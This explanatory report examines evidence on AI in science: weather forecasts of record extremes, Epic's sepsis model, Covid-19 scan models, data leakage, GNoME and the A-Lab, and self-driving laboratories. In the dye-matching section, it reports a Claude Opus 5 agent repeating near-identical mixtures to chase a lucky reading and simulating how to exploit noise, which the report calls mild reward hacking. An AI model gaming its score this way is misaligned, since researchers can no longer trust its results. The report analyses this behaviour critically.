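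These results depend on which data the forecasts are scored against. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's operational analysis, to which developers had tuned both learned models. For 2022, the operational analysis has 795,818 records and ERA5 has 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. Against ERA5, the learned models lost much of their advantage, and on some measures the IFS did better. Wessel and colleagues therefore also scored the forecasts against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw IFS's Brier score for records by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours, and the GenCast version improved on it by 7% and 16%. All the models looked worse at individual stations, where 50–52% of records lay above every learned forecast, compared with 62–63% for the IFS.

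In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four learned ensembles on cold and wind as well as heat, at lead times of up to ten days. They scored only the part of each forecast beyond the old record, and counted all days, including those without a record. Two days ahead, the learned models beat the IFS ensemble by 18–34% for heat and 34–41% for cold. Three of the four also beat it on wind, by 16–19%, but a small version of GenCast did 29% worse. The advantages generally shrank at longer lead times.

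For heat, the lead grew to 55–62% when the threshold was set two standard deviations above the old record (measured by how much the monthly maximum varies from year to year). This doesn't fully answer the worry about unfamiliar conditions, because the temperature got that high in only 28 cases and most of the gain came from days when it didn't. The IFS had forecast such extremes about eight times too often, so much of the learned models' lead came from raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's overall error was 18% larger than that of the IFS, though a test on those cases alone favours a model that forecasts extremes too often.

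Van Velthoven and colleagues also repeated the comparison of single-value forecasts for 2020 on a coarser grid. For temperature records selected from ERA5, the learned models did better when forecasts were checked against ERA5, and HRES did better when they were checked against its own analysis. For wind, HRES had smaller errors on observed records with either reference. The best learned ensembles therefore seem to have overtaken the physics-based ensemble on record heat and probably on record cold, but the evidence on wind is mixed. Both October studies cover a single year, and neither tested extreme rainfall.

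### The Epic sepsis score

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that can damage organs and kill. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before the condition becomes obvious. In 2018 the software company Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a risk score from a patient's electronic record every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and published the results in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76–0.83, but the Michigan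 team found 0.63.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. The 843 cases it caught made up 12% of the stays with an alert, so staff had to assess about eight patients to find one case. Since about 7% of all patients developed sepsis, an alert less than doubled the estimated risk.

The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between the two AUCs largely to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong on its own terms. But under this definition the model predicts when doctors will recognise sepsis, which is of little use once they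 have done so.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, using a different type of model that hospitals can tune on their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, using scores the model had produced in live use. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, close to or above the 0.83–0.86 Epic had reported. The old version, running silently on the same patients, had an AUC of 0.65–0.84.

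The new version is clearly better, but it still raises many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold to catch 60% of cases, only 13–26% of the patients flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged across hospitals from 14 to 37 on the model's 100-point scale, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more cases than expected. Wong and colleagues also had to leave out 10–30% of sepsis cases because the patients fell ill within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, which the model needs to give a dependable score.

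Even the improved AUC depends on whether researchers calculate it per patient or per prediction. They usually take each patient's highest score before sepsis begins, although staff see a new score every 15 minutes and must decide whether to act on it. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) calculated the AUC both ways for 31,951 hospital stays and got 0.86 per patient but only 0.62 per prediction.

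### Covid-19 on chest scans

Early in the pandemic, researchers built hundreds of models to diagnose Covid-19 from chest X-rays and CT scans, or to predict how ill patients would become. For *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020), Roberts, Driggs and colleagues searched for all such work from January to early October 2020. They found 2,212 papers, of which 415 looked relevant and 61 described their methods well enough for a detailed review. None of the 61 models was of potential clinical use. The published version of the review, which the University of Cambridge summarises, covers 62 models and reaches the same conclusion.

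The papers reported high accuracies, ranging from 88% to 99% for the X-ray models with the best-performing designs. But 47 of the 61 papers tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data, and 54 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. Many used images from public collections to which anyone could contribute, with no way of confirming the diagnoses. Some compared adults who had Covid-19 with children who didn't. As Healthcare in Europe explains, a model trained on such images could do well just by telling children from adults.

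Some of the models in the review may have worked, but their developers hadn't shown it. The field has since produced better evidence, with a similar weakness. *Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Detecting COVID-19 Pneumonia on Chest Imaging*, a January 2026 review, concludes that AI can match human readers in controlled settings but often does worse on data from elsewhere.

### How data leakage inflates a score

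In one of the Covid-19 papers, researchers claimed to have tested their model on an external dataset, but they hadn't noticed that the dataset included the two collections they had used for training. This is data leakage, and a simple example shows how much difference it can make.

Suppose a model diagnoses 70% of new patients correctly but has memorised its training images and gets all of those right. Its developers test it on 200 images without realising that 80 are copies from the training set. The model gets all 80 copies right and 84 of the 120 new images, so its reported accuracy is (80 + 84) / 200 = 82%. Copies in the test set can also make the worse of two models look better. A competing model that diagnoses 75% of new patients correctly, tested on 200 images without any copies, would appear seven points worse even though it is five points better on new patients.

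Leakage can also occur when researchers use the whole dataset to choose variables or fill in missing values before separating the test cases, or when a model has access to a variable that gives away the answer. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect sepsis. Wong and colleagues list this input among the likely reasons for the model's poor performance elsewhere.

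Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews that had found leakage in published research. They counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields. Their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, included 648 papers in 30 fields when last updated in May 2024.

That total is a poor measure of how common leakage is, since it includes only papers that someone checked and found faulty. The individual reviews are more informative, and their results vary widely. Reviewers found problems in 156 of 171 papers on predicting legal outcomes, 53 of 100 in one review of neuropsychiatry and 11 of 58 in software engineering. Medical fields make up most of the list, but in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan say they suspect this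 is because medical researchers check each other's work more. They think the total is a vast underestimate.

Kapoor and Narayanan also reran the analyses in four papers on predicting civil wars, each of which had reported that complex models beat logistic regression, a much older statistical method. All four contained leakage, and once it was corrected, the complex models did not perform substantially better. The errors were visible only in the code and data. Only 13 of the 61 Covid-19 papers came with public code.

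People made all of these mistakes when they chose the data, split it into training and test sets, and wrote up the inflated results. The models only returned estimates. A fair assessment has to compare research agents' errors with this record as well as AlphaFold's.

### Why errors last longer in medicine

Weather researchers disagree about forecasts of extreme weather, but they can settle much of the disagreement quickly because many of the forecasts are public. Zhang and colleagues, Wessel and colleagues, and Van Velthoven and colleagues all used WeatherBench 2, an open archive of forecasts from competing models. However, Physics World reports that technology companies keep some of the newest models private.

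Outside tests of medical scores take longer to arrange. Researchers need access to patient records and a hospital that already runs the software, and the result may not apply to other hospitals. The Michigan study appeared three years after Epic released its first model, and the first large study of the second version across several health systems appeared four years after that version's release. Hospitals also do some checking themselves. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records, according to ASTP, the federal office for health technology policy, and Healthcare Dive reports that 82% of those hospitals had evaluated its accuracy. However, hospitals reported these figures themselves, and Wong and colleagues still say that hospitals commonly start using sepsis tools without validating them locally.

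Predictions are also harder to check in medicine because a sepsis alert, unlike a rain forecast, can make the predicted outcome more likely to be recorded. The alert can lead a doctor to order antibiotics and laboratory cultures, and researchers use those orders to decide who had sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new version came in, which suggests that the effect was small in their study.

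Even a clear negative result may not change what hospitals do. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version of Epic's model.

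## Predicted crystals and the robot laboratory A-Lab

On 29 November 2023, *Nature* published two linked papers on inorganic crystals, a class of solids that includes most battery electrodes and computer chips. One described GNoME, a Google DeepMind tool that predicts which crystals are stable. The other described the A-Lab, a laboratory in Berkeley, California, where software chooses recipes for predicted crystals, robots carry them out, and more software decides whether they worked. The papers shared two authors and relied on the same kind of physics calculation, so the predictor and the autonomous laboratory are unusually easy to compare. Chemists soon challenged the main claims of both papers.

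### How GNoME finds stable crystals

GNoME estimates a crystal's energy from the arrangement of its atoms. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes a neural network that treats each atom as a point and links any two atoms less than 4 Å apart. Each point starts with only the atom's element. The network then passes information along the links several times, so that each atom's description reflects its surroundings, and a final layer converts the result into an energy per atom. The first training data came from the Materials Project, a public database of materials whose energies were computed with density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation. GNoME therefore learned to predict the results of this slower calculation, not laboratory measurements.

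A crystal with low energy is still unstable if its atoms can reach an even lower energy by separating into other substances. Suppose X is a pure element with its energy set to zero, and a known compound XY has an energy of −0.40 electronvolts (eV) per atom. A proposed crystal, X₃Y, contains the same atoms as two atoms of X plus one unit of XY, and that mixture averages −0.20 eV per atom. If X₃Y has an energy of −0.25 eV per atom, it is stable by 0.05 eV, or 50 meV, per atom. At −0.15 eV per atom, it would tend to break up. Chemists call the boundary formed by the lowest-energy combinations the convex hull, and a crystal predicted to be "stable" lies on it.

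Merchant and colleagues generated more than a billion candidates, mostly by replacing some or all of one element's atoms in a known crystal with those of another element. They used ten copies of the network to estimate each candidate's energy, checked the promising ones with DFT, and used the results as training data for the next round. Over six rounds, the share of selected structures that DFT confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to over 80%, and the network's typical error fell from 21 to 11 meV per atom. In a second search, which started from chemical formulas alone, the confirmed share reached 33%.

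The search found 2.2 million crystals that were stable compared with previously known materials. However, the new crystals also compete with each other, just as X₃Y competes with XY. Once Merchant and colleagues had added them all to the comparison, only 381,000 remained on the hull. Later discoveries could displace some of these too, just as GNoME's discoveries displaced at least 5,000 crystals that earlier databases had listed as stable.

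Merchant and colleagues also repeated some of the calculations with a more accurate form of DFT, and 84% of the new crystals with two or three elements remained stable. This is good evidence that GNoME predicts DFT results well, but it doesn't show whether anyone can make the crystals.

### Are the predicted crystals new and useful?

The best laboratory evidence for GNoME comes from chemists working independently of it. Its starting data dated from 2021, and by publication 736 of its stable structures matched ones that these chemists had made. The matches are about 0.2% of the 381,000, but this isn't a success rate, because nobody had tried to make most of the others. The number of failed attempts is also hard to know, since chemists rarely publish them.

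In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), Cheetham and Seshadri, two experienced materials chemists, welcomed the method but found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. They picked ten entries at random from GNoME's database of 384,870 stable structures and found a known crystal with essentially the same structure for every one. Ten is a small sample, but if a quarter of the database had no such relative, the chance of finding one for all ten would be only about 6%. A compound with a known relative can still be worth finding, and they were impressed that GNoME could find new compositions within one versatile family of alloys. But they objected to calling such results an "order-of-magnitude expansion" in the stable materials known to humanity.

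Some entries are impractical. About 42,000, or 11%, contain radioactive elements such as actinium, and a ton of uranium ore yields less than a milligram of actinium. One proposed fluoride contains whole fluorine molecules trapped in the crystal, which no known fluoride does.

A more common problem is atomic order. Many entries assign very similar elements, such as terbium and samarium, to separate positions in a regular pattern. In a real crystal they would almost certainly be mixed at random over the same positions. DFT compares energies at absolute zero and can favour the regular pattern by a tiny amount, but in a hot furnace entropy favours the random mixture. Ordering usually lowers a crystal's symmetry, and the effect is visible across the database. Its four most common symmetry types, which make up about 34% of the entries, all lack a centre of symmetry. Among the 24 most common types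 in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main archive of experimental structures, only one lacks a centre, and it accounts for 1%.

Merchant and colleagues had acknowledged part of this in their paper, which listed disorder and the difficulty of synthesis among the open problems. They argued that a larger catalogue is useful because it gives researchers more to search. For example, they identified 528 promising lithium-ion conductors, 25 times as many as an earlier study, though these are also computed results that need testing. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning* (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), was less cautious and presented the 2.2 million crystals as discoveries.

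### From target to recipe and back

People chose the A-Lab's targets. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) searched the Materials Project for crystals labelled "theoretical" that were predicted to be stable or within 10 meV per atom of stability. They removed compositions that appeared in two collections of known materials, then those likely to react with air. From the remaining 146, they chose the ones they had ingredients for. They used Google DeepMind's data only as a second check on stability, so the A-Lab was not testing GNoME's new crystals, although its targets came from the same kind of calculation.

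For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published procedures looked for similar known materials and proposed up to five sets of ingredients. A second model proposed a temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and measured its X-ray diffraction pattern in an eight-minute scan. Software then estimated which compounds were present and in what proportions. If the target made up more than half of the product, the A-Lab stopped working on it. Otherwise, an algorithm planned another attempt.

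For the iron phosphate CaFe₂P₂O₉, for example, the first four recipes, at 1,100 °C, gave glassy products with little of the target. The algorithm repeated them at 800 °C, and each formed the same two intermediate compounds. These would release only 8 meV per atom by reacting to form the target, which is very little energy to drive a reaction between solids. The algorithm then tried other combinations of ingredients, and one formed a different intermediate that would release 77 meV per atom. Heating that mixture to 1,000 °C gave a product that was 75% target.

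The A-Lab tested 353 recipes in 17 days, and 30% of them produced their targets. In the corrected count, 30 of its 36 successes came from recipes based on published work, and the other six came from the learning algorithm that planned new attempts. The machinery was dependable. Over 18 months and 2,455 samples, about 3.9% of tasks failed, and the A-Lab lost about 0.5% of its samples to broken crucibles.

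### Why one diffraction pattern can fit two structures

When X-rays pass through a crystalline powder, they scatter strongly at certain angles, producing a series of peaks. The positions of the peaks depend on the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms it contains and where they are. To interpret the pattern, researchers use Rietveld refinement. They propose a structure, calculate the peaks it should produce, and adjust details such as the size of the repeating unit until the calculated peaks match the measured ones as closely as possible. A good match shows that the structure is compatible with the data, but another structure may match equally well.

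In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) give an example from the A-Lab's results, the target Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, which has tin and antimony in a fixed order. Chemists had already reported a compound of the same composition in 1986, with the two elements mixed at random over the same positions.

To see why X-rays can hardly distinguish the two, imagine a single row of positions. If tin and antimony alternate, the row repeats every two positions instead of every one, and the longer repeat creates extra peaks. Their strength follows the rule:

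extra peak intensity ∝ (f₁ − f₂)²

f₁ and f₂ measure how strongly each type of atom scatters X-rays, which depends mainly on its number of electrons. In this compound, tin has lost 4 of its 50 electrons and antimony has lost 5 of its 51. Both have 46 left, so f₁ and f₂ are nearly equal and the extra peaks almost vanish. Leeman and colleagues matched the A-Lab's pattern well using the known disordered compound and a little tin oxide. They concluded that this explanation was more likely because it didn't require a new compound.

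Sometimes the pattern does settle the question. The predicted crystal of Mg₃NiO₄ has magnesium and nickel in a fixed order. Magnesium has 10 electrons in this compound and nickel has 26, so the extra peaks from this ordering should be easy to see, but they were missing. The spacing of the atoms matched what chemists would expect from an ordinary mixture of three parts magnesium oxide to one part nickel oxide, a well-studied type of material.

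A mixture of several compounds can also be mistaken for one new compound. The A-Lab reported making Ba₂ZrSnO₆, but its proposed structure left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues explained all the obvious peaks with two known barium compounds and two of the starting ingredients.

### From 41 new compounds to 36 targets

The original version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 "novel compounds" from 58 targets in 17 days, and that 52 of the targets were believed to be previously unreported. Just over three months later, Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought most of its products had been misidentified and the rest were already known. They did not claim that the predicted crystals were impossible to make, and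 they praised the robots and the choice of recipes.

*Nature* published an *Author Correction* on 19 January 2026, almost 26 months after the paper. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They changed the word in the title to "inorganic". They had also reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, and reviewers had checked this work. The reanalysis confirmed 36 of the A-Lab's successes and left four inconclusive, because other known compounds could explain those patterns.

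Both sides arrived at the number 36, but they were counting different things:

| Figure | Where it appears | How it was reached |
|---|---|---|
| 41 of 58 | Original paper | Targets the A-Lab reported making on its own |
| 43 | Critique | The 41, plus two that people made by reheating samples |
| 36 | Critique | The 43, minus seven that made up less than half of their samples |
| 40 of 57 | Correction | The 41 of 58, minus one compound that was in the training data |
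| 36 of 57 | Correction | The 40, minus four inconclusive results |

The corrected success rate is 63%, down from 71%. It depends on a generous definition of success, because Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered version of a target if it has the same overall composition and crystal structure. They also acknowledge that many samples contain prominent by-products.

The correction and the critique therefore conflict less than they first appear to. If the A-Lab made the disordered lead compound from 1986, Szymanski and colleagues can count it as a success while Leeman and colleagues count it as a known material. Leeman and colleagues were largely right about whether the products were new. The two groups still disagree about what some samples contained, and the correction probably has the better evidence because Szymanski and colleagues had the original measurements. Leeman and colleagues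 had to recover the data from published graphs and did not regard their alternative fits as definitive.

The corrected paper's supplement lists earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for 44 of the A-Lab's 57 targets. Szymanski and colleagues made or claimed to have made 38 of those 44 (86%), including the two that needed human help, and 4 of the other 13 (31%). Leeman and colleagues considered the original evidence for all four inadequate. Part of the gap may arise because chemists have already made the easier compounds. The A-Lab's recipes also come from published work, which offers less guidance on unfamiliar materials. Whatever the reason, 63% is probably too high an estimate of the A-Lab's success rate for materials that nobody has made before.

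One of the better-supported results is CaFe₂P₂O₉, the iron phosphate that took the A-Lab several attempts. It is the only one of the 36 successes in the critique by Leeman and colleagues for which they marked none of their four types of error. Mineralogists also found the compound in nature and described it as a new mineral, crocobelonite, in a paper that appeared after the A-Lab team submitted theirs. The prediction was evidently sound, and the A-Lab found a way to make the compound without a published recipe.

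### Errors in prediction and in interpretation

Leeman and colleagues recorded which errors affected each of their 36 cases. The two most common were a lack of evidence for the predicted atomic order, in 24 cases, and a very poor match between the proposed structure and the measured pattern, in 18. Some cases had both:

| | Match not marked very poor | Very poor match |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted order | 16 | 8 |
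| Not marked with this error | 2 | 10 |

They also found that in eight cases the structure compared with the pattern was not the one originally predicted, and that in three cases the ICSD already listed the compound.

The problem with atomic order began in the predictions. The Materials Project represents every compound as ordered, so it can label an ordered version "theoretical" even when chemists have already made the disordered one. Leaving out disorder can also easily change which structure looks most stable. In a rough calculation for Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, if tin and antimony mix completely at random at 1,000 °C, ideal mixing lowers the free energy by kT ln 2, or about 76 meV, for each atom that mixes (k is Boltzmann's constant and T the absolute temperature). Since 4 of the 21 atoms mix, the reduction is about 14 meV per atom overall, more than the 10 meV margin the team allowed when choosing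 targets. GNoME's predictions have the same weakness.

The A-Lab failed to make 17 of its targets, and Szymanski and colleagues attribute three of those failures to errors in the computed energies. One was YbMoO₄, which looked stable only because the Materials Project's calculations underestimated the stability of a competing oxide. The A-Lab can therefore help correct such predictions if it identifies its products correctly. Most of the other failures involved reactions that were too slow, and people made two of those targets by using a higher temperature or by regrinding and reheating the sample.

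The very poor matches are mainly a problem of automated interpretation. A neural network proposed which compounds were present, and a second program did the refinement. Szymanski and colleagues had trained the second program on just eight diffraction patterns, all from the same lithium manganese oxide, and tested it on three mixtures of two simple compounds. The A-Lab then used it on products, many of them mixed with by-products, from targets that together contained 33 elements, which was a severe distribution shift. The program's training also rewarded closer matches to the pattern, but as the tin and antimony example shows, even an excellent match can't always identify the compound.

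People were partly responsible for the published claims. When an automated match was poor, the team analysed the pattern by hand and sometimes substituted a disordered structure for the predicted one, often without recognising that the disordered compound was already known. The team also designed the literature search, which missed many earlier reports, and reviewers accepted the paper. These mistakes resemble those in the Covid-19 scan papers, where people also reported more than their tests could support.

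Autonomy could still make an interpretation error more harmful. GNoME's incorrect predictions stay in a database until someone tests them. In the A-Lab, a false success ends work on a target, and a misidentified intermediate enters a record of reactions that the algorithm uses to skip experiments. That record can cut the number of recipes to test by up to 80%, so a few wrong entries might rule out good recipes. Szymanski and colleagues expect incomplete identification to make the search less efficient but not to stop it, and they do not measure the effect of wrong entries. Laboratories that optimise a quantity an instrument can measure directly, such as the output of a solar cell, avoid much of this problem.

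Szymanski and colleagues recommend software that copes better with impurities and additional measurements such as electron microscopy and mass spectrometry. An undated talk abstract from the MACH Conference describes an A-Lab that uses electron microscopy as well as X-ray diffraction. Electron microscopes can have detectors that show which elements are in each grain of a powder, which would help expose mixtures like the one reported as Ba₂ZrSnO₆. But a list of elements would not show whether tin and antimony were in a fixed order, because the ordered and disordered compounds contain the same elements in the same proportions.

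## Self-driving laboratories that optimise a measured quantity

A self-driving laboratory combines robotic equipment with software that uses the results so far to choose the next experiment. The A-Lab is one example, and its hardest task was to work out which substance it had made. Many others have the easier task of raising or lowering a quantity that an instrument measures, such as the amount of gas a catalyst releases or the amount of protein in a test tube.

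### Choosing the next experiment

People choose the goal, the conditions the robot may vary and the instrument. The robot then tests a few conditions. A statistical model uses the results to predict the outcomes of untried conditions, a rule picks the next one to test, and the cycle repeats. This method, called Bayesian optimisation, is the most widely adopted in the field, according to a review by Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026), *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*. Bayesian optimisation can find good conditions among a vast number of possibilities with relatively few experiments.

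For each untried condition, the model gives a predicted value, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures its uncertainty. The uncertainty is small near conditions the robot has already tested and larger further away. A common rule is to pick the condition with the greatest expected improvement, the average amount by which it would beat the best result so far, with a worse result counting as zero. If the goal is a high value and the uncertainty follows a normal distribution, the formula is:

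EI = (μ − b)·Φ(z) + σ·φ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ

Here b is the best result so far, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the normal curve at z.

Suppose the best yield so far is 70%. Recipe A is similar to the one that achieved it, and recipe B is unlike anything the robot has tried:

| | Predicted yield (μ) | Uncertainty (σ) | z | Expected improvement |
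|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe A | 72% | 2 points | 1 | 2 × 0.841 + 2 × 0.242 = 2.17 points |
| Recipe B | 68% | 10 points | −0.2 | −2 × 0.421 + 10 × 0.391 = 3.07 points |

The rule picks B, which will probably do worse than the current best but has a reasonable chance of doing much better. If the robot then measures a yield of 66% for B, the uncertainty about B shrinks, its expected improvement falls almost to zero, and the rule picks A next.

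A poor model slows this search but doesn't make the final claim false, because the claim is only that one recipe gave a better reading than another, and the robot measured both. Other laboratories can check it by following both recipes and measuring the results. The A-Lab's claims were harder to check because they depended on interpreting diffraction patterns. In an optimising laboratory, though, the best of several hundred readings is usually partly due to luck, and the measured quantity may not capture what people wanted.

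### Adam and the mobile robotic chemist

Adam, one of the first robots to run whole cycles of research, tested hypotheses instead of optimising. Ross King's team at Aberystwyth University, working with biologists at Cambridge, described it in 2009. Adam looked for the genes that encode certain yeast enzymes. Its software used a logical model of yeast metabolism and a gene database to propose candidate genes, then planned experiments on yeast strains that lacked them. The robot grew the strains with and without particular nutrients and measured their growth.

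Adam tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and found statistically significant support for 12 that had no earlier evidence. King's team then searched the literature and found that earlier research already supported six of the others, which Adam had tested as new because its database was incomplete. Those six provided a useful, unplanned test of Adam's results, and its growth data gave significant support to five of them.

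The team also purified the proteins made by three of the genes and tested them directly. All three had the predicted activity, but one was already in the literature, so only two of the 12 new findings were confirmed this way. The rest depend on growth measurements, which can be misleading. In one further case, removing a gene clearly changed the yeast's growth, but the gene's known role in cell signalling could explain the change, so the hypothesis may well have been wrong. People also did much of the preparation. According to the University of Cambridge, two of its researchers helped build the model of yeast metabolism and designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions.

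The system in *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone, Gusev and colleagues, 2020) is closer to the usual design. A free-roaming robot used laboratory instruments much as a person would to search for better photocatalysts, materials that use light to produce hydrogen from water. It ran 688 experiments in eight days, using a form of Bayesian optimisation to search ten variables at once. Testing every combination of just three settings per variable would take 59,049 experiments, or almost two years at the same rate.

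The best mixtures were six times as active as the initial ones. That is a large gain, but its size depends on how good the initial mixtures were, and we can't tell from it how much a chemist or a random search would have gained from 688 experiments. Later systems have worked at a similar scale. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) reports, for example, that Flex-Cat ran 680 catalysis experiments in three searches that each had several goals.

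### GPT-5 and the cost of making a protein

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported a much larger search, in which a language model chose the experiments (OpenAI, *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis*). Cell-free synthesis makes proteins in a mixture of cell extract, DNA and other ingredients, without growing living cells. The goal was to make a standard fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram.

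In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 design plates that each held 78 recipes in four copies. A program rejected designs that broke the laboratory's rules, and Ginkgo's robots mixed the rest and measured how much protein each recipe made. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next round. Over six months, the laboratory tested 36,000 recipes.

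The best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe. It also made 27% more protein per litre. The comparison is fairly good because Smith and colleagues used the same ingredient prices as the earlier group. However, they took that group's yield from its paper instead of making the recipe themselves, so some of the difference could come from differences between the laboratories. The two companies also did their own re-tests, so these weren't independent.

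It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from GPT-5's choices. The published recipe cost $1,676 per litre of reaction mixture, and the figures for the new one imply about $1,283. Roughly five-sixths of that saving came from using less cell extract and DNA, the most expensive ingredients. But the laboratory's standard protocol fixed the amounts of both, so GPT-5 probably didn't choose to reduce them. Its recipes may still have helped keep the yield high with less extract.

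People also made improvements between rounds. They diluted some ingredients so that the robots could dispense them more accurately, and bought others that GPT-5 had suggested. Before the fourth round, they improved the cell extract, changed the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access, more detailed data and the rival group's paper. Performance then jumped, but with so many changes at once, nobody can say which mattered most. Smith and colleagues also report no comparison with random recipes or Bayesian optimisation, and a simpler method might have done as well with 36,000 tests.

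GPT-5 proposed ingredients outside the original list, which ordinary Bayesian optimisation can't do, and several of them ended up in the best recipes. Before it had access to the rival paper, it had also suggested some of the ingredients behind that paper's savings. It made few serious errors in the plates that went to the robots. Smith and colleagues found two flawed designs among 480, including one in which a unit-conversion error left only glucose and ribose in the wells. However, the checking program had already removed an unknown number of bad designs.

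How well a recipe worked depended on the container and the protein. The $422 figure comes from tests done by hand in small tubes, where the recipe made 3.04 grams per litre. In the 384-well plates that the robots used for most of the search, the same recipe made only 0.29 grams per litre, the lowest of the six finalists. Smith and colleagues think the difference is largely due to oxygen supply. They also tried another finalist on 12 other proteins, and only six were visible in a standard gel test.

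### A language model against Bayesian optimisation

A small experiment at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory made the direct comparison that the Ginkgo study lacked. Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, had a robot mix red, yellow and blue dye with water to match a target. The robot measured how much light each mixture absorbed at three wavelengths. Bayesian optimisation with an expected-improvement rule chose the mixtures in three runs, and an agent based on Claude Opus 5, which could write and run code to analyse the results, chose them in three others. The instructions described only inputs and outputs, to keep the agent from using what it knew about colour.

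Each run had 48 experiments and took about four hours. The errors below are in units of optical density, a measure of absorbed light:

| Target | Experiments needed, Bayesian optimisation | Experiments needed, agent | Smallest error, Bayesian optimisation | Smallest error, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 34 | 23 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 3 | No match in 48 | 11 | 0.029 | 0.010 |

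The agent matched every target sooner, but much of its lead may come from how each run began. The Bayesian runs started with 12 random mixtures, none of which matched the target. The agent started with an equal mixture of all four liquids and then tried each liquid on its own, which took five experiments. It matched two targets before the Bayesian method would have made its first informed choice. A fairer test would give both methods the same starting mixtures. Each method also had only one run per target, and Qin and colleagues accept that a confident conclusion may require more experiments.

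Once the agent judged that the remaining error was mostly noise, it began repeating nearly identical mixtures to get a lucky reading. On the third target, it ran simulations to work out how best to exploit the noise, though this didn't reduce the error. This is a mild form of reward hacking. The repeats make the smallest errors in the table less informative, but they don't explain the agent's quick matches on the first and third targets, which came earlier. Scoring each recipe by the average of several readings would remove most of the incentive.

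The instrument's readings were also an unreliable measure of colour. On the second target, the two methods found mixtures that matched it closely at all three wavelengths but looked different to the eye. People had chosen those wavelengths because the instrument already had filters for them. Neither method could have detected the problem, because it received only the readings.

### AutoLabs and the details of a procedure

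Someone also has to turn an idea for an experiment into instructions that a robot can follow. At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, this can take a scientist and an engineer weeks. PNNL built AutoLabs, a group of language-model agents, to write these instructions from a plain-English description. The instructions are for a robot called Big Kahuna, which mixes, heats and stirs chemicals. AutoLabs doesn't choose experiments to improve a result.

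In *AutoLabs* (2026), Panapitiya and colleagues tested 20 versions of the system on five experiments, running each version ten times. They compared the resulting procedures with correct ones they had written by hand. Using a language model trained to reason before answering improved the procedures most. Models without this ability made mistakes such as treating a 1% solution of a chemical as the pure chemical. In the most accurate version, the typical error in chemical amounts was about 3% of the range of amounts in the experiment.

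These tests ran without human help, and whenever AutoLabs asked a question, it received a standard reply telling it to use its best judgment. The researchers then had three data scientists and software engineers answer its questions, and the procedures for the simple and moderately difficult experiments were less accurate than with the standard reply. A systems engineer who knew the robot well got better results on most of the experiments by correcting calculations and the order of steps. In one case, AutoLabs left density out of a calculation and flagged the omission in a table, where the engineer thought a non-expert might miss it.

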